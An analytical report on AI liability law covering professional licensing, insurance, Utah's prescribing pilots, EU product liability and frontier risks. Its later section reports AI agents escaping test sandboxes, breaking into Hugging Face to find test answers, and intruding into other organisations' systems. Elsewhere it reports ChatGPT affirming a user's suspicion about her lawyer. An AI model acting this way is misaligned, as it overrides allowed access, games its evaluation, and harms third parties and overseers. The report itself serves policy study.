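Courts and insurers have mostly applied existing rules to AI, but legislators have begun to write new ones. American state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July (Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Some of the new laws and bills rely on a licensed professional to check the AI, others reserve certain work for licensed people, and a few arrangements let AI act before any professional has looked at the case.

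### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 12 June 2025. Under the bill, nobody could sue an AI developer over its product's errors if a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client and the developer had published certain information about it. The client could still sue the professional, but an insurer that paid the client for the professional's mistake probably could not recover the money from the developer in a negligence claim.

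A learned professional is someone with specialised training and a licence, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using tools such as AI. If a doctor approved every AI recommendation without reading it, an injured patient could argue that the doctor had not exercised independent judgment and so did not meet the definition, and that the developer therefore had no immunity. The drafters probably meant to describe professionals in general, but the text allows this argument.

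To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the AI's behaviour, including system prompts that users do not see. The developer can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product tends to fail and what it is suitable for.

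The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it misses this deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm caused by the failure to update, although VentureBeat (2025) reports the loss of protection without these limits. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its legal research tool miscalculates filing deadlines, and it publishes nothing. A lawyer who relies on the tool misses one filing deadline on 20 March and another on 10 April. The developer keeps its immunity for the first, unless its silence was reckless. It loses immunity for the second only if the client proves that the failure to publish a warning caused the loss.

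The bill does not require the developer to correct the fault. Once the developer has published a warning, it can continue selling the tool and keep its immunity, unless doing so is reckless.

Lummis argues that unclear liability discourages investment and leaves professionals unsure who is responsible for what. She presents the bill as a fair exchange in which developers disclose how their products work and professionals use their judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised her office, tentatively endorsed the bill with three reservations: a developer could keep its specifications secret by giving up the immunity, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much.

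The disclosures would help clinics choose safer tools, but the bill would leave some patients with nobody to sue. If a careful doctor relies on a tool with a fault that no doctor could have noticed, the doctor has not been negligent and the developer would be immune.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and had not become law by 1 December 2025, when it was meant to take effect. It will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would leave the duties of doctors and lawyers unchanged, so it would complement professional control of them. It would replace developers' liability with a duty to publish, so clients would depend even more on the professional's care and insurance.

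### Insurers' denials and biased tools

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. The law still relies on professionals, because only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant field, can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI must also take the patient's own history into account and cannot rely solely on data about groups. State regulators can inspect the tools.

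This law complements professional control because it combines state inspection with a doctor's judgment. Its weakness is that it does not specify how closely the doctor must review each case. A doctor who reviewed 500 recommended denials in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each, and experiments on automation bias suggest that the doctor would miss many mistakes.

A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and doctors who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their patient care decision tools used factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They had until May 2025 to begin. The rule addresses a problem that malpractice law seldom catches, since a patient who got slightly worse care because a tool scored her too low could rarely prove negligence.

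The rule applies to the tool's user, although it is the developer who knows which factors the tool uses. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that from 28 December, another federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools work and perform. A small clinic will then find it harder to check a tool for bias.

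### Therapy and professional titles

In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist would, and a therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Maine passed a similar law in April 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it bars mental health professionals from using AI for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication.

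These laws are less flexible than a standard of care. If chatbot therapy proved safe and effective, malpractice law would eventually let therapists use it, but therapists in Illinois would have to wait for the legislature to change the law. The Illinois law is easiest to enforce against companies that advertise an AI therapist. It is less clear how it applies to a general chatbot that isn't advertised that way, even if someone talks to it about depression every night.

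California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, reserves titles, rather than tasks, for licensed professionals. An AI product's advertising and answers may not use terms that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. California's health licensing boards can act against companies that develop or deploy an offending product. However, a company can comply by changing how its chatbot describes itself without changing the chatbot's advice. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) mentions a narrower Oregon law that bars AI from using protected titles such as "nurse".

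### Chatbots accused of practising law

Older laws against practising without a licence may also apply to chatbots. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the insurer's claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out Nippon's allegations against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that she had signed a release ruling this out. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it replied that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including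 one with a fabricated citation. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to the Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it also describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice. That is a little unfair, since a legal textbook can help people who have no lawyer without practising law. The better objection is that a textbook does not read someone's letters and advise on them. Courts have often treated applying the law to a particular person's circumstances as the mark of legal practice, and ChatGPT allegedly did so here.

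Nippon's case has problems too. Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, not the person who received the advice, and an Illinois court decided in 1841 that the state's licensing law existed to protect litigants from the mistakes of unqualified representatives. Nippon also sued under that law, which was written with individuals in mind, rather than under a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon can at least point to what Dela Torre's filings cost it. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), another federal court in Illinois dismissed a law firm's claim against a company that sold a "robot lawyer" because the firm could not show an injury.

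Nippon's case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on another lawsuit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice that led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His alleged injury is much closer than Nippon's legal bills to the harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

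New York legislators have proposed a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

Laws that reserve work or titles for licensed professionals complement professional control by applying its limits to software. They could fill a gap in the courts, because licensing bodies cannot discipline people who represent themselves. But a broad ruling for Nippon could lead developers to stop chatbots from drafting any court papers. That would protect people like Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and received correct advice, but it would take this help away from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

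### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI products that would otherwise break its professional rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs an agreement with the company and the profession's regulator. The agreement relaxes particular state rules for one product for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

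The first prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how it works. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians are supposed to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone. The AI then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

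Progress has been slow. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Tanner reported in November that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement between its AI and doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports weaker results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal and the physician disagreed, which does not prove that the AI was wrong. The physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review.

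In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little individual review. This point is reasonable, because the AI should be compared with a hurried doctor rather than an ideal one, but the memorandum acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

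Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI can start a treatment. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers mild to moderate acne in adults. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and it refers severe cases and pregnant patients to a person. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample.

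The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the pilot can advance to the next stage, the physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss any case in which its safety rules forbid a prescription. The final stage involves monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

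Audits of that size are better at measuring a common fault than at catching a rare one. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a month and prescribed wrongly for five of them, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of those five. That may be good enough for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but not for a blood thinner. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

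### Who pays when Utah's AI is wrong

Utah has kept malpractice law in place and strengthened the insurance requirement. Every AI prescription carries a physician's name and licence, and patients can still sue for malpractice. Each company must either insure itself or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI's output. This protection is valuable because a developer in Alabama was able to limit its responsibility with a clause in its software licence.

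The arrangement has two weak points. First, a start-up that insures itself may be unable to pay for a serious injury, whatever its agreement with the state requires. Second, once the AI works alone, the physician named on a prescription may never have seen the patient's answers. The patient would have to argue that the physician had approved a bad protocol or supervised it carelessly, or sue the company directly. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says that courts have not settled these questions, mostly because nobody has brought such cases. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) adds that discipline becomes much harder without reliable records of how the AI reached its decisions.

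A draft bill that Utah's office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session would answer some of these questions. It defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before that output takes effect. Nonalgorithmic explains that this excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician who has too little time or information to judge the case. Only the first of Nolla's stages would meet this definition.

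AI that acts without such review could operate only under an agreement with the state, and the agreement could not waive malpractice liability. Whoever controlled the AI, including its developer, would be liable as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. If a clinician acted on an AI's wrong advice and nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error, courts would presume that the clinician met the standard of care. Unlike the RISE Act, the draft does not extend that protection to the developer.

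Utah's pilots therefore replace the rule that a licensed person must decide each case, but they keep malpractice law and make insurance compulsory. Other proposals would replace more of professional control. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft bill for state legislators to copy, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of health care provider. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a federal bill that would let AI prescribe approved drugs where state law authorised it.

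### Garfield.Law

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority has authorised an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, without waiving its rules. It announced the decision in May 2025. Garfield.Law uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The AI drafts letters and court documents, and the client has to approve each step. The AI does not propose case law, which removes the most notorious source of hallucinations. At launch, one of the founders checked every document, but he planned to move to checking samples.

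This resembles Nolla's staged review of low-risk work, but the legal position is simpler. Garfield.Law is both the service's developer and the regulated law firm, so a client does not have to work out whether to sue the developer or the firm. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, and the regulator can discipline them or the firm. The firm must also buy insurance on the regulator's minimum terms, under which insurers cannot exclude AI. Professional control therefore now applies to the firm rather than to each document, and no new statute has replaced it. This would be hard to copy in most American states because they do not allow people without a law licence to own a law firm.

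### European liability law

The European Union puts more of the cost on developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the software kills or injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

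The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or just bad information. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, the usual result of a lawyer's or accountant's mistake.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against professionals who use AI carelessly therefore still depend on each country's law.

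The main difference between these approaches appears when a careful doctor follows an AI recommendation with a fault that no doctor could have noticed.

| | Is the doctor liable? | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | No | No, if it met the conditions for immunity |
| Utah's draft bill | Courts presume not | Possibly, because the draft gives it no protection |
| EU directive | Depends on national law, but usually not without fault | Yes, if the fault makes the software defective and it injured the patient |

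Of the three, only the European directive would let this patient get compensation without proving that somebody was careless. It complements professional control because doctors keep the same duties and patients gain a second defendant who may be better able to pay. The directive does not help a client who loses money because a lawyer relied on faulty AI. That client still has to prove that the lawyer was negligent.

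## How far the professional model reaches frontier risks

Malpractice law and the European directive both start with an injured person who can identify a doctor, lawyer or manufacturer to sue. Frontier risks, the possible large-scale harms from the most capable AI systems, mostly threaten people who never hired a professional or bought a product. Three cases show how much of the professional model still applies. In the first, a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. In the second, a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon. In the third, AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's systems, as happened in July 2026.

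| | AI-enabled cyberattack | Help with a biological weapon | Agents that escape a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a licensed professional involved? | Rarely, unless the target is a law firm or similar business | Probably not | No |
| Does the developer owe the victim a duty? | Uncertain, because a criminal chose the target | Uncertain, and the victims could be anyone | More likely, because the developer ran the agents itself |
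| Can the victim prove causation? | Often not, because nobody may learn that AI was used | Only if the help made success much more likely | Usually, if the developer's records become available |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually, unless the attack hits many targets at once | Not if the weapon kills very large numbers | Probably, for the incidents disclosed so far |
| Is there a professional custom to judge by? | For securing networks, but hardly for preventing misuse of a model | Not a settled one | Not a settled one |

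### When a criminal uses the model

Professional rules cover only a small part of the first case. If the target were a law firm, its clients could complain that it had failed to protect their secrets, and a bar regulator could discipline the partners. But no licensing body has authority over the hacker or the people who built the model.

The hospital could sue the developer for negligence but would probably lose. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer who carries out the usual testing and safety training is unlikely to be liable when a criminal gets around the safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Courts ask whether the developer took recognised precautions, and seldom whether it should have released the model at all. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether they needed such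 a large car.

The hospital may not even know that it has a claim. When an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never discover AI's role, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

In the biological case, a record of the conversation could prove that the chatbot helped, but not that the attack would have failed without that help. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers would succeed on their own and 15% succeed with the chatbot's help. Of every three attacks that succeed with its help, two would have succeeded anyway. Every victim's family would therefore lose if it had to prove that the attack would probably have failed without the chatbot, even though the chatbot caused a third of the deaths.

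Even a family that could prove causation might collect very little. If an attack killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would come to $10 trillion, far more than the developer could pay.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The test environment's only route to the internet was supposed to be a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges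 that hundreds of agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The first incidents dated from April, but when Anthropic got in touch in late July, the two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Until then they could not have sued, because they did not know about the intrusions.

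Once a victim does know, ordinary law handles this case better than the other two, because no criminal intervenes between the developer and the harm. Herbosch notes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that many scholars think AI's opacity and unpredictability undermine the usual rules of causation. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts don't always need to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court could infer fault without seeing the underlying data. OpenAI's records are also unusually full, and include the agents' written reasoning.

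Some of these records could help a claimant prove carelessness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance, and the hacking tests resumed. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI has claimed it learned this from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and that it linked this to Hugging Face the next day.

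The main lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack have come from a campaign group and a state, and neither seeks compensation for the company. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in September for an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. The group can rely on a California law that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Intent may be harder to establish. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has yet decided how to apply a hacking statute's intent requirement when a program causes the intrusion without human direction.

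California sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and for misleading the public about the company's testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, which would deter nobody. The total could be far larger if the court counted each user OpenAI had misled.

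English law has an old rule on liability for dangerous things that escape, but it is a poor fit for an AI agent that travels over the internet. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owner of a reservoir had to pay, without proof of negligence, after its water flooded a neighbour's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that the rule now covers only isolated escapes from land.

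### What cyber insurance did not achieve

If developers faced more liability, they would buy more insurance, and insurers might then make them more careful, as they did with anaesthetists. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would have this effect because, in their view, insurers have done little to reduce customers' exposure to cyberattacks despite trying for more than two decades.

One problem was a lack of data. State laws made companies report thefts of personal data, so most early cyber policies covered only those. Companies did not have to report most other attacks and usually kept quiet about them. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in these attacks in 2019 and 2020, and then had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

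Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its defences, but clients and brokers resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on its premium. Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which defences had been in place, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred to keep this out of the record in case somebody sued.

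Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with frequent, visible accidents such as self-driving car crashes, but they expect the old problems to return in a worse form for most risks from generative AI and agents. Insurers might help a developer limit its liability, for instance by hiring lawyers early or requiring symbolic safeguards, without making its models any safer.

This argument is convincing for the cyberattack and the biological weapon, where insurers would have few claims to study and might not know that AI was involved. It is less convincing for escaped agents, since the developer keeps detailed records of its own tests and 80 incidents at one company would give an insurer plenty to examine. The argument also applies more to insurance than to liability, because a developer rich enough to pay its own damages has a reason to take care even if no insurer understands its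 models.

### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make developers liable in two new ways. The first is strict liability, on the ground that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The hospital in the first case would no longer have to prove negligence, but it would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack. Florida's attorney general has already included a strict liability claim in a suit against OpenAI over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

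The second change deals with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. His example is an AI that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. Some suffer side effects and sue, and the court makes the company pay for their injuries and for the much greater danger that the AI's behaviour revealed. OpenAI itself has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", Weil's term for such cases.

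The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and its models have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer can expect one every ten years, and damages of $10 billion each time would make it pay for the full expected harm. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion. The developer could pay only a tenth of that, so it would have far too little reason to take care.

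OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that near misses involving escaping agents may be frequent. Known near misses involving biological weapons are probably much rarer, since a failed attempt to make such a weapon may never come to light.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen, which Weil acknowledges requires better methods for assessing risk. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit. If Hugging Face proved losses of $5 million, it would be unlikely to win more than about $45 million in punitive damages. A legislature might instead create a fine for near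 misses, but the proposal would then depend more on regulators than on private lawsuits.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges further limits to his own case for liability. Developers could move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that use AI have little to fear from damages. Liability also gives a company too little reason to pay for safety research that would benefit its competitors.

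### Compulsory cover on the nuclear model

The nuclear industry has another way of paying for accidents too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

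*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against their catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a single specialised insurer should provide the cover, ideally a mutual that the developers own jointly. A developer could not use its own insurance subsidiary, because the risk would then stay within the company.

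A single insurer would avoid one of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because it could inspect its customers closely without losing them to a rival that asks fewer questions. The developers would also have a reason to watch each other, since each would lose money through another's carelessness. If five of them each promised $20 billion towards a disaster at any one of them, victims could claim up to $100 billion. That would cover the damage from a very large cyberattack, but only 1% of the $10 trillion in the biological example.

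For this to work, a legislature would have to compel the developers to join, and the insurer would need access to unreleased models and the power to charge more for dangerous ones. It would have to set prices with hardly any past claims. Five developers would also spread the risk much less widely than the owners of more than 90 reactors do, and they are rivals with secrets to protect. Governments often back private insurers when losses could be this large, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions what would justify using public money for private technological risks.

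Weil rejects a cap on AI liability like the one for nuclear power. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but that it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, and that regulators do not know how to make frontier AI safe the way they know how to make a reactor safe. A legislature could meet his objection and still require insurance, by leaving liability above the insured amount unlimited.

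### Licensing the people who build AI

All these proposals act on companies. Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, instead proposes turning AI engineering into a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete standard training and show competence, and they would then be bound by technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints, and an engineer whose work fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to practise.

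Sharma uses the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19 to show what goes wrong without licensed engineers. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in less than four weeks, and later studies found basic errors in how the tools were trained or tested. None was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. A licensed engineer could have refused to release such a tool and told an impatient employer that releasing it would be malpractice.

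The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this idea. At least one team at OpenAI knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, and a professional duty to report such dangers might have got this information to the people who later restarted the tests. But a statute can require or protect such reports without licensing anyone. Sharma's licence would also have to cover more than commercial products, since the model behind most of the attack was for internal research and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

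Professional discipline works best when one person is responsible for a decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan. A frontier model is the work of a large organisation, and a tribunal might struggle to determine which engineer's mistake let the model escape. The tribunal could hold a named person responsible for each test, as audit regulators do with the partner who signs the report. That would help only while people do most of the engineering, but California notes in its complaint that developers are seeking to have AI models build the next generation of models.

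The industry could also come to control a licensing system. Most people qualified to write the rules work for the developers or hope to, and established companies could support training requirements that keep smaller competitors out. Medicine and law have long faced the same criticism. Sharma accepts that professions can restrict competition, but argues that even their harshest critics see a need for them where mistakes affect the wider public and customers cannot judge expert work.

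### Whether developers deserve the deference that doctors get

If AI engineers became professionals, they might ask courts to judge them by their own customs. Choi considers whether they merit this customary-care standard even without a licence. He points out that courts deferred to doctors, largely out of distrust of juries, long before medicine had its modern licensing system.

Rebecca Crootof's review in Jotwell lists Choi's three conditions for this deference. The work must involve so much uncertainty that practitioners need room for judgment, it must sometimes cause serious harm even when done well, and practitioners must provide an essential service to society. Choi finds that AI development meets the first two conditions, because training a model depends partly on trial and error and even competent work produces some harmful results. In 2024 he thought it did not yet meet the third,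 which is one reason he favours strict liability for now. Whether it meets the third is more open to dispute now that most legal professionals say they use generative AI for work.

Crootof shows how developers would benefit from a customary-care standard. OpenAI could argue that it does more to prevent harm than most similar companies, and therefore more than custom requires. It has already made a related argument against California's lawsuit, saying the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer faces. That argument would be close to a defence under a strict custom rule, but not under Learned Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, because a whole industry can be careless.

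Choi sees the lack of settled practice as a reason to doubt that AI developers should have a professional standard yet, while Sharma thinks the field would develop one by creating a profession. Sharma may be right about the long run, but courts have to decide cases in the meantime, and deferring to a custom that hardly exists would mostly protect the developers who acted first.

Courts need not apply one standard to everything a developer does, an issue Crootof also raises. They defer to doctors' judgments but hold a pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills to the ordinary standard of reasonable care. How to train a model may call for expert discretion, but whether a machine running hacking tests is connected to the internet is a simpler question that a jury could judge with some help from a security expert.

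### Auditors for AI companies

Other proposals would have outsiders examine the company from the inside, as financial auditors do. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers' safety and security. It proposes several levels of assurance, based on how much the auditors can see and how much they must rely on what the company tells them.

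Something like this has begun voluntarily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated why OpenAI's models misbehaved and published their own report. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts from the company's incidents. By contrast, California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. Outsiders invited by a company may therefore learn more than the state's lawyers, but the company decides whether to invite them again.

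A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI safety has no equivalent rules, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement beyond broad ideas such as testing and transparency. Auditors could still check simpler facts, such as whether a test environment is really offline, whether anyone reads the logs promptly, and whether the company follows its own policies. Such checks might have prevented Anthropic's three incidents.

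A harder problem is that developers would pay their own auditors. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client. An AI auditor would have even fewer clients to choose from. If it earned its income equally from three developers, one critical report could cost it a third of its revenue. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fee, and could inspect the auditors' files as the PCAOB does.

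AI auditors would also need rules against checking their own work. Anthropic's three incidents began in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. A company that builds a developer's tests should not also certify that those tests are safe.

The public could not rely on lawsuits to keep AI auditors honest. Under the reasoning in *Ultramares*, a hospital that suffered a cyberattack would probably have no negligence claim against the auditor who had approved the developer's safeguards. AI audits would therefore need a public inspector at least as much as financial audits do.

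### What a statute can require before anyone is harmed

Unlike a malpractice claim, a statute can apply without a victim, a duty of care or proof of causation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

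OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under this law. According to KQED, the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. It is reasonable to exempt misbehaviour in a test meant to provoke it, but the exclusion makes much less sense once the model has left the test and attacked another company.

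Schwarcz and Wolff praised SB 53 because incident reports could give insurers and governments the data that cyber insurers lacked. The law will not provide that data if it does not cover the most informative incidents. California could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, including during a test, and to tell the victim promptly. Telling victims would also help the courts, since organisations like those Anthropic's models broke into would at least learn that they had a claim.

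Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The law also lets each developer write its own safety plan, so developers resemble a profession that sets its own standards without a licensing body to enforce a minimum. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

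Weil would prefer to rely on liability, but concedes that governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they approve drugs, if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warning shots. Approval would be the closest equivalent to a professional licence, except that the system would have to qualify instead of the engineer. It suits the biological case best, because a regulator could refuse a dangerous model before anyone used it. The regulator would have to be able to judge the developer's tests, and the process would have to begin before release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's testing program.
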